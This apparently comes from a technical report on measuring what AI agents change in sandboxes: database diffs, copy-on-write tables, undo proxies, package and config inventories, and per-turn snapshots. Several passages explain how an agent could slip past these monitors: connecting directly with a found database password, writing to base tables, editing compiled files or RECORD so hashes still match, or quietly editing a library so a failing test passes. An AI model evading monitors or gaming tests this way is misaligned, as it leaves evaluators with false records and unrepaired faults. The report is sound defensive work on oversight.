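This makes some of the scores hard to interpret. Grok-4.1-Fast scored far higher than its pass rate, so its failed runs must have earned many partial points. Claude-Haiku-4.5's score was almost the same as its pass rate, which suggests that its failed runs earned very little, unless the tasks it passed had unusually few assertions. In those failed runs, it may have made few of the requested changes, or made them along with side effects. An evaluator would respond very differently to these two problems, and could use the diffs to tell them apart.

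The benchmark also compares only the tables of the replicated service, which is what Pysklo and colleagues mean by the full environment state. The diff doesn't cover the shell's separate file system, where the agent can create temporary files. An agent that saved a private Slack message to a local file would still get a clean result.

The tables also leave out parts of the real services, including notifications and analytics, because the agent can't see them. To check the replicas, Pysklo and colleagues sent the same requests to the real services and compared the structure of the replies, such as field names and error codes. Replies with the same structure don't establish that both systems change the same stored data. If deleting a folder also removed its shared links in the real service but not in the replica, the diff would omit the removed links.

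### AppWorld

State-based checks for unwanted changes are older than Agent-Diff. *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) simulates nine everyday apps with about 100 fictitious users and includes 750 tasks for agents that work by writing code. Its tests examine the final state, so an agent can complete a task in different ways. They also check for unexpected changes, termed "collateral damage" in the paper. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, solved about 49% of the normal tasks and 30% of the harder ones.

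*ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models, uses the AppWorld benchmark. According to the paper, AppWorld's apps store their data in 101 database tables with 370,000 rows, and each task has several hand-written assertions about the final database. One of the nine apps is a file system, so the database also includes an agent's changes to the simulated user's files. Agent-Diff, by contrast, doesn't record the files in the agent's own shell.

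AppWorld differs from Agent-Diff mainly in how much has to be written by hand. Its task authors wrote assertions for each task, while Agent-Diff applies one general rule to everything that the assertions don't mention. Later systems also examine side effects. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, for example, inspects what agents leave behind in simulated business tools.

### Diverting writes inside PostgreSQL

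Copying every table twice is practical when a benchmark's database is small. For a real application, recording each write as the agent makes it may be more efficient. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (Roy and Hölzel, 2026) does this inside PostgreSQL, so that an agent can work with an application's real data without altering it.

Their software replaces each table with three objects. If the shop ran on PostgreSQL, these would be:

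- `products_base`, the original table under a new name;
- `products_changes`, an initially empty table for the agent's writes;
- `products`, a view that combines the other two.

A view is a stored query that programs can read like a table. The application still reads and writes `products`, so its queries don't have to change. A trigger is a procedure that the database runs in response to a write. When the agent sets the teapot's price to 21, a trigger copies the teapot's row, applies the new price to the copy and stores the copy in `products_changes`. The view then shows the new price, while `products_base` still contains the old one.

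After the run, `products_changes` contains the record:

| session | operation | id | name | price | deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | Teapot | 21 | no |
| A | 2 | 4 | Kettle | 39 | no |

The table also stores the time of each write. The old price is in `products_base`, so joining the two tables by key gives an ordinary row-level diff. The record is more detailed than a diff because it links each change to an operation. It can also include a row that the agent created and later deleted, which a comparison of two dumps would miss. An evaluator who wants only the net change can have the software drop such rows.

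Roy and Hölzel grade a run by comparing it with a reference session in which someone performed the task correctly. The structural score is

matched / (matched + missing + extra),

where each term is a number of changed rows. Matched rows are in both sessions, missing rows only in the reference session, and extra rows only in the agent's. New rows often get random identifiers, so the software pairs rows by their contents where necessary. A separate content score measures how similar the values in the matched rows are, and the default overall score is the average of the two.

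Suppose again that an agent makes both requested changes in the shop and then deletes the mug. Two rows match and one is extra, so the structural score is 2/3. The content score is 1, so the overall score is 0.83. Agent-Diff would score the same run zero.

Scoring the session again after each operation shows where it went wrong. The structural score rises from 0 to 0.5 after the new price, reaches 1 after the kettle, and falls to 0.67 after the deletion. But the score is a poor safety test, because one wrong deletion among 100 correct changes lowers it by only 1%, however important the deleted row was.

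Roy and Hölzel tested the method on Plane, an open-source project management application. They used 20 workflows, such as assigning a backlog of bugs or preparing a sprint. Claude Opus 4.6 recorded the reference sessions, which Roy and Hölzel reviewed. Each of five models attempted every workflow twice, for 200 sessions in total.

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.32 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.43, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.95 and 0.96. The two weakest models mostly left work undone. GPT-4.1 produced only 16% of the rows it should have, although 92% of the rows it wrote matched the reference. The records of its tool calls helped explain the missing rows. Plane's documentation referred to "work items" and the prompts to "issues", and some models failed to find the right operation.

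After Roy and Hölzel added the word "issues" to the tool descriptions, they ran every workflow once more with each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 0.98 and GPT-4.1's to 0.79. Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may be smaller on other tasks because the rerun used the same 20 workflows that had exposed the problem.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 0.80 in the first two runs, but in one workflow it wrote 47 extra rows, mostly unrequested changes to labels and assignees. The reference session for that workflow needed only five write requests. The model kept writing extra rows after the change to the tool descriptions.

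Connecting Plane to the recorder took about 250 lines of code, plus more for managing the experiment. The application has to pass a session ID and an operation ID with each of the agent's requests, and Plane's developers would have to maintain a list of tables for the recorder to skip. The recorder doesn't capture changes to those tables or any reads, although repeated searches were a useful sign that an agent was lost.

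### Saving the old values in a proxy

Planarian, a recovery system that Guo and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps its record of changes outside the database. The agent's changes reach the real tables, and a proxy stores the actions that undo them. The proxy handles requests to services that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for giving agents access to tools.

For a database, the proxy turns each of the agent's SQL statements into three:

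1. A statement that saves the rows the agent is about to change.
2. The agent's own statement.
3. A statement that saves the keys of the rows it affected.

All three run in one transaction, so the database completes either all of them or none. For the shop, the proxy would save the row (2, Teapot, 24) before the price change and the key 4 after the insertion. To undo the run, it would work backwards through its log, deleting row 4 and then restoring the teapot's old row.

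The rows saved in the log contain only old values, so an evaluator who wants a diff has to read the new values from the table. If the agent changes a price twice, the log contains both the original price and the price after the first change.

The proxy refuses any request that it has no way to undo. This makes sense for recovery, but in a study of agents it changes what the agent can do. An agent that tries to run an irreversible command gets an error, and the evaluator has to look for the attempt in the proxy's request records.

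Guo and colleagues measured how much time Planarian added on 50 PostgreSQL tasks from BIRD-Interact, a benchmark for writing database queries. They recorded an agent's requests and replayed them with and without Planarian, which took a snapshot of the sandbox after every request and undid the changes at the end. Planarian added 3% to the total time. Each request took 1.3 times as long, but this slowdown accounted for less than 0.3% of the total time because the agent spent far more time waiting for the model. The rest of the added time came from taking sandbox snapshots and undoing the changes.

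### Comparing the methods

Dumps and table copies take more time and storage as the database grows, even if the agent changes very little. The overhead of the other two methods depends mainly on how much the agent does, although copy-on-write also adds work to every read because the view has to combine two tables.

| | Dump or table copies | Copy-on-write tables | Planarian's proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
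| Cost grows with | Size of the database | Number of reads and writes | Number of requests |
| Covers | Every table included | Writes to tables not on the exclusion list | Supported requests through the proxy |
| Changes undone during the run | Missed | Can be recorded | Can be recorded |
| Rows that triggers change | Included | May be missing | May be missing |
| Direct connection to the database | Covered | Can bypass the recorder | Bypasses the recorder |
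| Real data during the run | Changed | Unchanged | Changed, with an undo log |

Changes made by triggers are particularly hard to record. Suppose the shop's original `products` table has a trigger that adds a row to `price_history` after every price change. Comparing dumps from before and after the change will show the new row, but not that a trigger wrote it. With copy-on-write tables, the agent's new price never reaches the original table, so the trigger doesn't run and the history row is missing.

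The same is true of automatic deletions. If deleting a product normally deletes its reviews, the reviews remain under copy-on-write because the product is still in `products_base`. The agent may then see reviews for a deleted product. Roy and Hölzel leave these cases to future work.

Planarian's proxy lets triggers run normally. Guo and colleagues describe the proxy as saving the rows that the agent's own statement affects, and they don't discuss triggers, so the log might be missing the row that the trigger added to `price_history`. Restoring the old price to undo the run would fire the trigger again and add a second row, unless the proxy disables the trigger.

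An agent with shell access may also find the database password in a settings file and connect directly. A later dump will include any changes it makes this way. Planarian's proxy won't record them, but the sandbox snapshot will contain the database files if they are in the sandbox, as in the shop example. The copy-on-write triggers run inside PostgreSQL, so they still intercept direct writes to the view. However, a direct connection may lack the session ID that the application normally supplies, and an agent can bypass the triggers by writing to `products_base`. An evaluator can prevent most of these problems by giving the agent's account no rights to the base tables, or by blocking every network route to the database except the proxy.

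Some databases can create a branch, a separate version that initially shares its data with the original, which avoids having to either copy everything or intercept writes. Guo and colleagues mention two such databases, Neon and Dolt, that Planarian could use instead of its undo log. In *Vive la Différence*, Zhu, Whittaker and colleagues (2025) added branches to PostgreSQL, and an efficient way to compare two of them, to test new versions of an application against old ones. An evaluator could give each agent a branch and compare it with the starting point. The comparison would include direct writes and the effects of triggers, but not changes that the agent undid.

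If the database is small enough, an evaluator can check a recorder by comparing dumps taken before and after the run. Under copy-on-write, the base tables should be identical in both dumps if no one else is using the application, and any difference is a write that the triggers did not intercept. With Planarian, a row that differs between the dumps but is missing from the proxy's log must have changed by another route, such as a trigger, a direct connection or another user.

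## Packages, configuration and the level of detail of a diff

Package managers, the programs that install and remove software, keep lists of what they have installed. An evaluator can compare two of these lists much like two database tables, with the package name as the key and the version as the value. An upgrade that replaced dozens of files then appears as a single entry.

### Package inventories

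Debian and Ubuntu use the package manager dpkg, while Fedora and Red Hat systems use rpm. Python has pip, and JavaScript has npm. These commands print their lists:

```
dpkg-query -W -f '${db:Status-Abbrev} ${Package} ${Version}\n'
rpm -qa
pip list --format=freeze
npm ls --all --parseable --long
```

The evaluator runs the relevant commands in the sandbox before and after the agent's work, sorts the output and compares it. For the shop, the two pip lists differ in one package:

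```
< pricelib==1.4
> pricelib==1.5
```

The dpkg command includes a status code because dpkg keeps listing a removed package as long as its configuration files remain. With npm, the key has to include a directory, since one project can contain several versions of the same package. The last two npm options print that directory.

The lists don't show whether the agent asked for a package or pip added it as a dependency. pip can record this in an installation report. Debian's *installation-report.md*, a copy of pip's documentation, describes a `requested` field that is true for packages the user named and false for their dependencies. The report also gives the address each package came from. pip writes the report only during an installation, so the evaluator has to turn it on before the run.

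### What an inventory misses

If the agent downloads a program into `/usr/local/bin` or compiles one itself, no package manager lists it. A file diff will include the program, and running `dpkg -S` or `rpm -qf` on its path shows whether it belongs to a package.

A pip list covers only one Python environment. If the agent creates a virtual environment (a directory with its own set of packages) in `/app/.venv` and upgrades `pricelib` there, the system's pip list doesn't change. Pip creates a directory with a name ending in `.dist-info` for each package it installs, so searching the disk for these directories finds the packages in every environment. The search also finds copies bundled inside other packages, such as the copy of `wheel` inside `setuptools` in a repository of GeneNetwork, a genetics project.

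An agent can also edit a package's files without changing its version number. This is especially easy with an editable install, in which Python loads the package from the developer's working source directory. pip's list of installed files leaves out that source code. In a GitHub discussion, a developer notes that any list made at installation would go out of date as soon as someone added or deleted a file.

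Two builds with the same version number can behave differently. Fedora released four builds of the Python package `requests` 2.32.3, the third of which fixed a crash that occurred when a file of security certificates was missing. rpm distinguishes the builds by a release number after the version, but pip prints 2.32.3 for all of them. The difference can also affect security. OpenEmbedded's `python3-requests` adds a fix for a 2026 vulnerability to version 2.32.5 without changing that number.

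Python's *PEP 710* (2023) proposes that installers save the download address and hash of each package next to its files. An evaluator could then distinguish two builds even if no one had saved an installation report.

### Verifying installed files

Some package managers can check whether the files of a package have changed since installation. According to Red Hat's *Verifying*, `rpm -V` compares each file's size, hash, permissions, type, owner and group with the information from the original package. `rpm -Va` checks every installed package. If the agent had edited a file in the rpm build of `requests`, the output might be:

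```
S.5....T.    /usr/lib/python3.12/site-packages/requests/adapters.py
```

The letters show that the file's size (`S`), hash (`5`) and modification time (`T`) differ, and each dot marks a property that still matches. A `c` before the path would mark a configuration file, which administrators often edit on purpose. Unlike `docker diff`, this check catches an edit that keeps the file's length and resets its modification time, because rpm reads the contents.

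Maximum RPM's *Using RPM to Verify Installed Packages* explains that packagers can turn off individual checks for individual files. rpm also doesn't report a file that the agent added to a package's directory, since the package has no record of it. If the agent upgrades a package, rpm compares the files with the new version, so a clean result doesn't mean that nothing changed during the run. The evaluator should also run the verification before the agent starts, because some files in the image may already fail it.

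Debian's equivalent, `dpkg -V`, checks file contents but not permissions. pip has no such command, and `pip check` tests only whether the installed packages are compatible. But most Python packages include a `RECORD` file, which an evaluator can use to write a check. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Recording installed projects*, each line contains a file's path, hash and size. The evaluator should use a copy of `RECORD` from outside the sandbox, since an agent that edits a package can edit its `RECORD` too.

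`RECORD` usually has no hashes for `.pyc` files, which are Python's compiled copies of source files. Python normally runs the compiled copy if the source file's size and modification time match the values saved in that copy. An agent could therefore change what a program does by editing the compiled copy without touching those values, and every hash in `RECORD` would still match.

Some packages have no `RECORD`. The guide advises Linux distributions to rename or remove the file if they want to stop pip from modifying their packages, and CentOS leaves it out of its build of `requests` 2.32.4. For those packages, the evaluator has to use the distribution's verification command.

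### Configuration

A small change to a setting can have a large effect, such as opening a server to the internet. Many settings are in text files, which an ordinary diff compares line by line. This works badly when a program rewrites the whole file. Suppose that the shop's `settings.json` contains one line:

```
{"currency": "USD", "tax": {"rate": 0.08}, "debug": false}
```

The agent turns on debugging with a script that also sorts the settings and spreads them over seven lines. A text diff shows one line removed and seven added. The evaluator can put both versions into the same layout with the program `jq` before comparing them:

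```
diff <(jq -S . old.json) <(jq -S . new.json)
```

Now the only difference is that `debug` changed from `false` to `true`. Other formats need their own parsers to read each file into a table of keys and values, but the tables can be compared in the same way.

Parsing discards comments and sometimes the order of the entries, which can matter. In an SSH client's configuration, for example, the first value that applies to a host takes effect, so moving a line can change which account the client logs in to. The evaluator should keep the original text as well. Some programs combine settings from several files. `git config --list --show-origin` prints all of git's settings with the file each one came from, and `sshd -T` prints the settings that an SSH server would use.

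Other parts of a Linux system's configuration are spread over many places:

| Configuration | Where Linux keeps it | How to list it |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts and groups | `/etc/passwd`, `/etc/group` | `getent passwd`, `getent group` |
| Administrator rights | `/etc/sudoers`, `/etc/sudoers.d` | Read the files |
| Scheduled jobs | `/etc/crontab`, `/etc/cron.d`, `/var/spool/cron` | Read the files, and run `systemctl list-timers --all` |
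| Services | Mainly `/etc/systemd/system` and `/usr/lib/systemd/system` | `systemctl list-unit-files` |
| Environment variables for new shells | `/etc/environment`, `/etc/profile.d`, `.bashrc` in each home directory | Run `env` in a new shell |
| Permissions | The file system | `find / -xdev -printf '%m %u %g %p\n'` |

Nearly all package and configuration data is stored in files, so a complete file diff would include changes to it. Separate lists of packages, accounts and settings are easier to interpret. For example, a changed hash for `/etc/passwd` could mean a new account or a corrected name, and comparing the lists of accounts shows which.

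The lists also catch changes that a manifest of only regular files misses. When an agent sets a service to start automatically, `systemctl` usually creates a symbolic link to the service's existing definition. In the many containers that don't run systemd, the program that `systemctl` controls, the evaluator has to look for these links directly.

Installing a package can change the configuration too, because many packages include scripts that run during installation. A package inventory might show one new database server, while the configuration lists show a new user account and a service that starts when the machine boots.

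### Strider

Windows and its programs store many of their settings in the registry, a database of named entries. *STRIDER*, by Wang, Verbowski and colleagues at Microsoft (2003), compared snapshots of the registry to find the setting that had caused a program to fail. The registry on a typical Windows XP computer had about 200,000 entries, far too many to check by hand.

Strider narrows them down in four steps:

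1. It compares a snapshot from a time when the program worked with a later one. Windows XP saved a suitable snapshot about once a day.
2. The user repeats the action that fails, while Strider logs the registry entries that the program reads.
3. Strider keeps only the entries that both changed between the snapshots and appear in the log.
4. It ranks what is left, giving less weight to entries that change often and more to those the program read early.

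Wang and colleagues tested Strider on ten failures that real users had experienced, reproducing them on computers in daily use. Comparing snapshots taken about a week apart typically narrowed 200,000 entries to about 2,000, and keeping only those logged as read by the program left fewer than 20. Strider ranked the true cause first in six cases, second or third in three, and 14th in one.

The diff worked less well on two different computers, where it removed only about two-thirds of the entries, partly because the computers had different programs installed. An evaluator who compares an agent's sandbox with a separately built one may have the same problem, so it's better to take both snapshots from the same sandbox.

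Strider can miss the cause if the program read the setting before logging began. Wang and colleagues repeated five cases with logs that started when the program launched, and the true cause fell in the ranking in four of them, once from 2nd to 17th. Strider can also miss the cause if a different program reads the setting. In one case, a pop-up blocker had interfered with a website, and a log of only the browser didn't include the entry responsible.

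How much each entry contains also matters. In another case, a single registry entry combined a setting with data that changed constantly. Strider treated the whole entry as unimportant because it changed so often, but it contained the user's problem.

The same approach could help explain why the shop no longer starts after an agent's run. The evaluator would log which files the shop reads as it tries to start, and look for those files in the diff. But this finds only changes that affect the failing program. If the agent had also created a new user account, the shop might never read it, and the search would miss it.

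### One upgrade at four levels of detail

Upgrading `pricelib` from 1.4 to 1.5 can produce one diff entry or several hundred, depending on the level of detail. `pricelib` is invented, so the counts below come from a real package, `wheel` 0.45.1, a small tool for handling Python packages. Its `RECORD` in the GeneNetwork repository has 68 entries: 28 source files, 28 compiled copies, seven files of information about the package, and five others, mostly licences.

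Suppose that both versions of `pricelib` have this layout and that version 1.5 replaces 20 lines of code, spread over three source files.

At the package level, the upgrade is one entry.

At the file level, comparing hashes produces 45 entries. The seven information files are in a directory whose name includes the version number, so they appear as seven deletions and seven additions. The other 31 entries are the three edited source files and all 28 compiled files. The compiled files change because each contains its source file's modification time, and pip rewrites every source file. Comparing modification times instead of hashes would produce 75 entries, because all 61 files outside the information directory would appear as changed.

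At the line level, the new code adds 20 lines and removes 20. The seven information files have 166 lines in GeneNetwork's diff, and a comparison that doesn't recognise the renamed directory would show them all as removed and added again. If both versions have the same number of lines, the total is 372, of which only 40 are code. This total excludes compiled files, which have no lines to compare.

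The 39 files with known sizes fill 79 blocks of 4,096 bytes. Because pip wrote new copies of all of them, a block comparison would find at least 79 changed blocks, plus those for the compiled files and directories.

Suppose that after the upgrade the agent changes one more line, in `pricelib/rounding.py`, so that the shop's failing test passes without a real fix.

| Level | Entries for the upgrade | Entries with the extra edit | What the evaluator can see of the edit |
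|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| File, by hash | 45 | 45 or 46 | At most that `rounding.py` changed |
| Line | 372 | 374 | The old and new text |
| Block | At least 79 | The same | Nothing recognisable |

The file count stays at 45 if `rounding.py` was one of the three files that the new version changed anyway. The evaluator would then see the file in the list but have no reason to suspect it. The line diff contains the edit, but as two lines among 374.

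Real diffs can be much more lopsided. In Hugging Face's *base changes*, a developer saved a whole Python environment along with a change to a project. The change to the main program added four lines and removed 55. The `RECORD` file of pip 24.0, one of the packages in that environment, alone added 1,024 lines.

To solve this, the evaluator can compare the installed package with the official release of version 1.5 instead of with version 1.4. This means downloading the release separately and checking the installed files against that release's `RECORD`. The diff then no longer includes the upgrade's own changes to the source code, and `rounding.py` is the only source file that doesn't match.

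### Why counts don't measure side effects

The number of entries in a diff is an unreliable measure of how much an agent changed beyond its task, because it depends heavily on the level of detail. Suppose one agent upgrades `pricelib` without being asked, and another deletes three photos that customers had uploaded. Counting files gives 45 changes for the upgrade and three for the deletions, but counting the package as one item reduces the upgrade to one change. This reverses which agent appears to have changed more, although neither did anything different. Most shop owners would care more about the photos, however the changes are counted.

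Even at one level of detail, the number of changes in a diff often reflects how a developer organised the software. Replacing a package is a single action, but Debian's *RECORD* for the small library `apipkg` 2.0.0 has 11 lines, while the one for pip 24.0 has 1,024. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in the Windows registry, where about 300 entries changed on a typical day on the computers they studied, but one large installation changed roughly 38,000 entries, or 16% of a computer's registry.

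Database rows also have this problem, since deleting one customer may also delete hundreds of orders. A total that combines rows, files and packages is even harder to interpret.

Counts are still useful for comparing runs of the same task if the evaluator uses the same instrument and settings each time. If 19 runs change about 50 files each and the 20th changes 4,000, someone should look at the 20th, and they will have to read the entries in its diff to decide whether it did any harm.

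### Keeping the detailed record

An evaluator can turn a detailed record into a coarser one later, but can't recover the edit to `rounding.py` from a list of package versions. The best approach is therefore to save the hash, permissions and owner of every file before and after the run, along with the contents of every file that changed. The dpkg and rpm databases are files, so the evaluator can make package lists from the saved files afterwards, but has to save the environment variables of a running shell separately.

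At about 150 bytes per file, a list of hashes for a sandbox with 100,000 files takes up around 15 MB before compression. The contents of changed files can take up more. The 39 files of `wheel` with known sizes total 221 KB, but MSYS2's *mingw-w64-i686-python-pip* lists pip 26.2.1 as 15.4 MB installed and 2.45 MB as a compressed package. If 1,000 runs each installed a package of that size, saving a compressed copy for each run would take about 2.5 GB. Storing identical files once would reduce this considerably, though compiled Python files often differ between runs because they contain modification times.

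From this record, a script can produce a short summary that doesn't hide edits inside packages:

1. List every file whose contents, permissions or owner changed.
2. Check each one against the official release of the package it belongs to.
3. Combine the files that match into one entry per package.
4. List all other files separately, with a line diff for text files.

For the shop, the summary would have one entry for the upgrade of `pricelib` and separate entries for `cart.py`, `old_cart.py`, `shop.db` and the edited `rounding.py`. The release has no hashes for the compiled files, so the script can compile the official source files with the same version of Python and compare the resulting code with the code in the shop's compiled files, ignoring the saved modification times. Any compiled file that still differs should get its own entry.

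## How often to capture, and what it costs

An evaluator can compare one snapshot from before the first turn with one from after the last, or take a new snapshot after every turn. Suppose the agent in the shop example works for 20 turns. A single comparison shows that `old_cart.py` is gone, but not when it disappeared. With a snapshot after every turn, the evaluator can see that the file disappeared in turn 7 and look up that turn's commands in the transcript.

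Frequent snapshots also catch more short-lived changes, such as a temporary file that exists from turn 12 to turn 15. They still miss a file that a single command creates and removes.

A per-turn record shows when something changed, but not always what caused it. For example, an agent might start a development server in turn 5, and the server might write a cache file in turn 16 while the agent is only reading documentation. The change would appear in the diff for turn 16, even though it resulted from the agent's action in turn 5.

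Snapshotting files this often adds little overhead, but snapshotting running processes adds a lot, so most research on frequent capture tries to save processes less often or to make each save smaller.

### How Crab chooses what to save

Wu and colleagues built Crab, published in April 2026, so that a sandbox can recover from a crash without losing much work. It checks for changes after every turn but saves only what changed:

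1. A proxy passes the agent's requests to the model. A new request means that the agent has finished the previous turn's actions, so Crab treats it as the end of the turn.
2. A monitor looks for changes. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, to log system calls that create, delete, rename or write to files. It also checks whether any process has started or exited, and reads the soft-dirty bits of those still running.
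3. Crab works out the net change since the last save. It then saves nothing, only the files, or both files and processes.
4. It makes the save while the model is writing its reply. If the reply arrives first, the proxy holds it back until the save is complete.

Crab uses ZFS snapshots for files and CRIU for processes. The log in step 2 is an event trace, but Crab clears it after each save, so an evaluator who wants to keep the list of files has to copy the log before it is cleared.

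To test the monitor, Wu and colleagues hand-labelled 2,063 turns from the agent iFlow-cli's work on 100 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| | Turns with a change, by hand | Turns the monitor flagged | Changes missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 575 | 609 | 0 | 98.3% |
| Processes | 99 | 99 | 0 | 100% |

The 34 false alarms came from files that the agent wrote and then deleted, which the net-change logic should have ignored. They do little harm, since each one only triggers an unnecessary file snapshot. A missed change would be worse. None of the 99 process changes in the sample was missed, but a sample that small could show no misses even if the true miss rate were as high as about 3%. The labels also cover only one agent on one benchmark.

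Most turns needed no save at all:

| Agent and benchmark | Turns | No save | Files only | Files and processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 14,335 | 87% | 5% | 8% |
| iFlow-cli, Terminal-Bench | 2,063 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 4,834 | 75% | 25% | Almost none |

SWE-bench is a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software projects. On these figures, taking a snapshot after every turn of a 100-turn Claude Code run would produce about 87 empty diffs. Those turns may still have had effects that Crab doesn't monitor. For example, if the shop's agent sent its test payment in a turn that left no lasting local change, Crab would save nothing for that turn.

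### What the text of a command reveals

Reading each command is a simple but unreliable way to predict whether it will change anything. In Wu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench recordings, shell commands made up 60.4% of all tool calls. They searched 12,483 of these commands for symbols that hint at a side effect. They found that 5.3% redirected output, 1.0% started a background job, and 16.2% used a pipe, which passes one program's output to the next and often changes nothing. About 70% had none of these symbols, but many of those commands run a script or program that could do anything.

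A command's text is more useful for identifying commands that are almost certainly harmless. DeltaBox, a sandbox by Dong and colleagues, has an optional setting that skips the process save when a command uses only listed read-only programs, such as `cat` and `grep`, and doesn't redirect output to a file. If DeltaBox can't parse a command, it does a normal save. It also checks for written files after a skipped save, so a mistake in the list doesn't lose a file change. In a typical code-repair run, this setting avoided 77% of the process saves.

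The two findings are compatible. A short list can be used to identify many harmless commands, particularly when an agent mostly reads code, but it can't show what the remaining commands did.

### The cost of saving everything

Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of save on a cloud server with 128 processor cores and fast local disks. A ZFS snapshot took 11.8 to 21.8 milliseconds in four tests, which included modifying 100 MB of data and creating 1,000 small files.

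CRIU was much slower when many sandboxes used it at once. With 16 simultaneous saves of 128 MB each, a save took 1.3 seconds. With 64 at once, each save took 7.8 seconds for 128 MB and 47.4 seconds for 1 GB. The 1 GB test wrote 64 GB in total, or about 1.35 GB a second.

They then compared tasks that had no saves with tasks that had a full save after every turn. These are the task times in seconds:

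| Sandboxes on the server | Claude Code: none | Claude Code: every turn | iFlow-cli: none | iFlow-cli: every turn | SWE-agent: none | SWE-agent: every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 107 | 107 | 104 | 107 | 197 | 198 |
| 32 | 106 | 146 | 103 | 117 | 197 | 198 |
| 64 | 111 | 340 | 106 | 179 | 198 | 199 |
| 96 | 126 | 476 | 111 | 232 | 202 | 202 |

With 96 sandboxes, full saves made Claude Code 3.78 times slower because the sandboxes competed for the disks. SWE-agent hardly slowed down, because its turns changed files but almost never changed processes. The runs with saves also included one deliberate crash and recovery, but this added at most three seconds with 16 sandboxes, so it can't explain much of the slowdown.

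With Crab, run times stayed within 1.9% of those without saves in all these settings. It made fewer process saves, and most finished before the model replied. The checks took a median of 31 to 72 milliseconds and also ran mostly during that wait.

With 16 sandboxes on a server, even the simple policy added almost no overhead, so an evaluator running only a few per server may not need selective saves.

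### Recovery without processes

Wu and colleagues also used these crashes to test which parts of the state an agent needs. For each agent, they took 100 tasks it had already solved, crashed each one at a random point, and replayed the remaining recorded actions from different amounts of saved state.

| Restored after the crash | Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | iFlow-cli, Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent, SWE-bench |
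|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes (Crab) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring files was enough on SWE-bench because its tests check the final code patch. Terminal-Bench tests the whole sandbox, and its tasks often depend on a program that keeps running.

Only 5% to 8% of turns on Terminal-Bench changed processes, yet leaving processes out of snapshots made more than half of the recoveries fail. An agent may start a server once and then rely on it for the next 50 turns. How often something changes is therefore a poor guide to whether a snapshot can leave it out.

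The replayed actions were fixed, so the agent could not notice a missing server and restart it, as some agents would in practice. But in the earlier experiment with a live model, restoring the files and the conversation led to success on only 34% of tasks.

### How DeltaBox makes saves smaller

DeltaBox saves both files and processes after each step but avoids copying what hasn't changed. Dong and colleagues explain in the November 2026 version of their paper that this works because each step changes almost none of the file data and only about an eighth of process memory.

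For files, DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS. Standard OverlayFS fixes its list of layers at mount time, but the modified version can make the current writable layer read-only and put an empty writable layer on top while programs are running. If a program has a file open during the switch, the kernel redirects its next write to the new layer. To undo a step, DeltaBox switches back to the earlier layers.

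Frozen layers are also useful for measurement. Each one contains the files that programs wrote during one step and whiteouts for the files they deleted, so it is almost a per-step diff. An evaluator still has to remove the false entries that unnecessary copy-ups create.

To save a process, DeltaBox copies the agent's worker process with `fork`, a Linux system call, then freezes the copy and keeps it as the saved state. The two processes share memory until one of them writes to it. DeltaBox also writes an incremental CRIU checkpoint to disk in the background. If the worker has other threads or child processes at that point, DeltaBox relies on the CRIU checkpoint alone, which is slower. This could happen if the agent left a development server running.

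Dong and colleagues compare DeltaBox with other ways of saving a sandbox. They measured three of the systems themselves and give only approximate ranges for the others:

| Method | Saves | Time to save | Time to restore | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Files | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s | Range |
| Copying the directory | Files | 100 ms to 10 s | 100 ms to 10 s | Range |
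| `docker commit` and restart | Files | 50 ms to 10 s | 1 to 10 s | Range |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Files | 10 to 100 ms | 10 ms to 1 s | Range |
| Firecracker virtual machine | Processes | 200 ms to 2 s | 120 to 700 ms | Range |
| CubeSandbox | Both | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | Measured |
| E2B | Both | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms | Measured |
| DeltaBox | Both | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Measured |

The measured figures are averages from code-repair tasks in which the agent searches through alternative fixes. The ranges are useful for ruling methods out but not for ranking them, because several overlap almost completely.

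DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds also excludes the CRIU checkpoint it writes in the background. Dong and colleagues put an incremental CRIU save at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The frozen process exists only in memory and disappears when the virtual machine stops, so an evaluator who wants to examine the processes later also needs the slower save. Restoring from the CRIU checkpoint took 9.29 milliseconds.

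Frozen processes also use memory. Without a limit on how many DeltaBox kept, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 saves.

DeltaBox's advantage is still large over whole tasks. When Dong and colleagues replayed 12 code-repair searches, DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the running time, compared with 64% to 86% for E2B and 74% to 104% for CubeSandbox.

However, the only files DeltaBox saves are those in the task's repository, so it would miss an upgrade of `pricelib` in the system's Python directory.

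### StateFork and Waypoint

The choice of tool can matter as much as the schedule. DAPLab released StateFork, a common interface for saving and restoring sandboxes, so that researchers can run the same agent with Docker, Podman, CRIU, Firecracker and other tools. It also released Waypoint, its own tool for use with StateFork, which saves files with OverlayFS and processes with CRIU. Waypoint was previously called Checkpoint-lite (DAPLab, *Waypoint*, 2026).

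Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, measured how long several tools took to save and then restore a sandbox. These are the combined times in seconds, all measured on one server:

| Modified data | CRIU | Docker | Podman | Podman with CRIU | Checkpoint-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.416 | 0.835 | 1.657 | 0.418 |
| 1 GB of memory | 0.760 | Not saved | Not saved | 9.921 | 1.079 |
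| 2 GB of memory | 1.445 | Not saved | Not saved | 18.154 | 1.757 |
| 1 GB of files | Not saved | 5.097 | 7.935 | 14.735 | 2.499 |
| 2 GB of files | Not saved | 6.915 | 12.914 | 26.648 | 4.622 |

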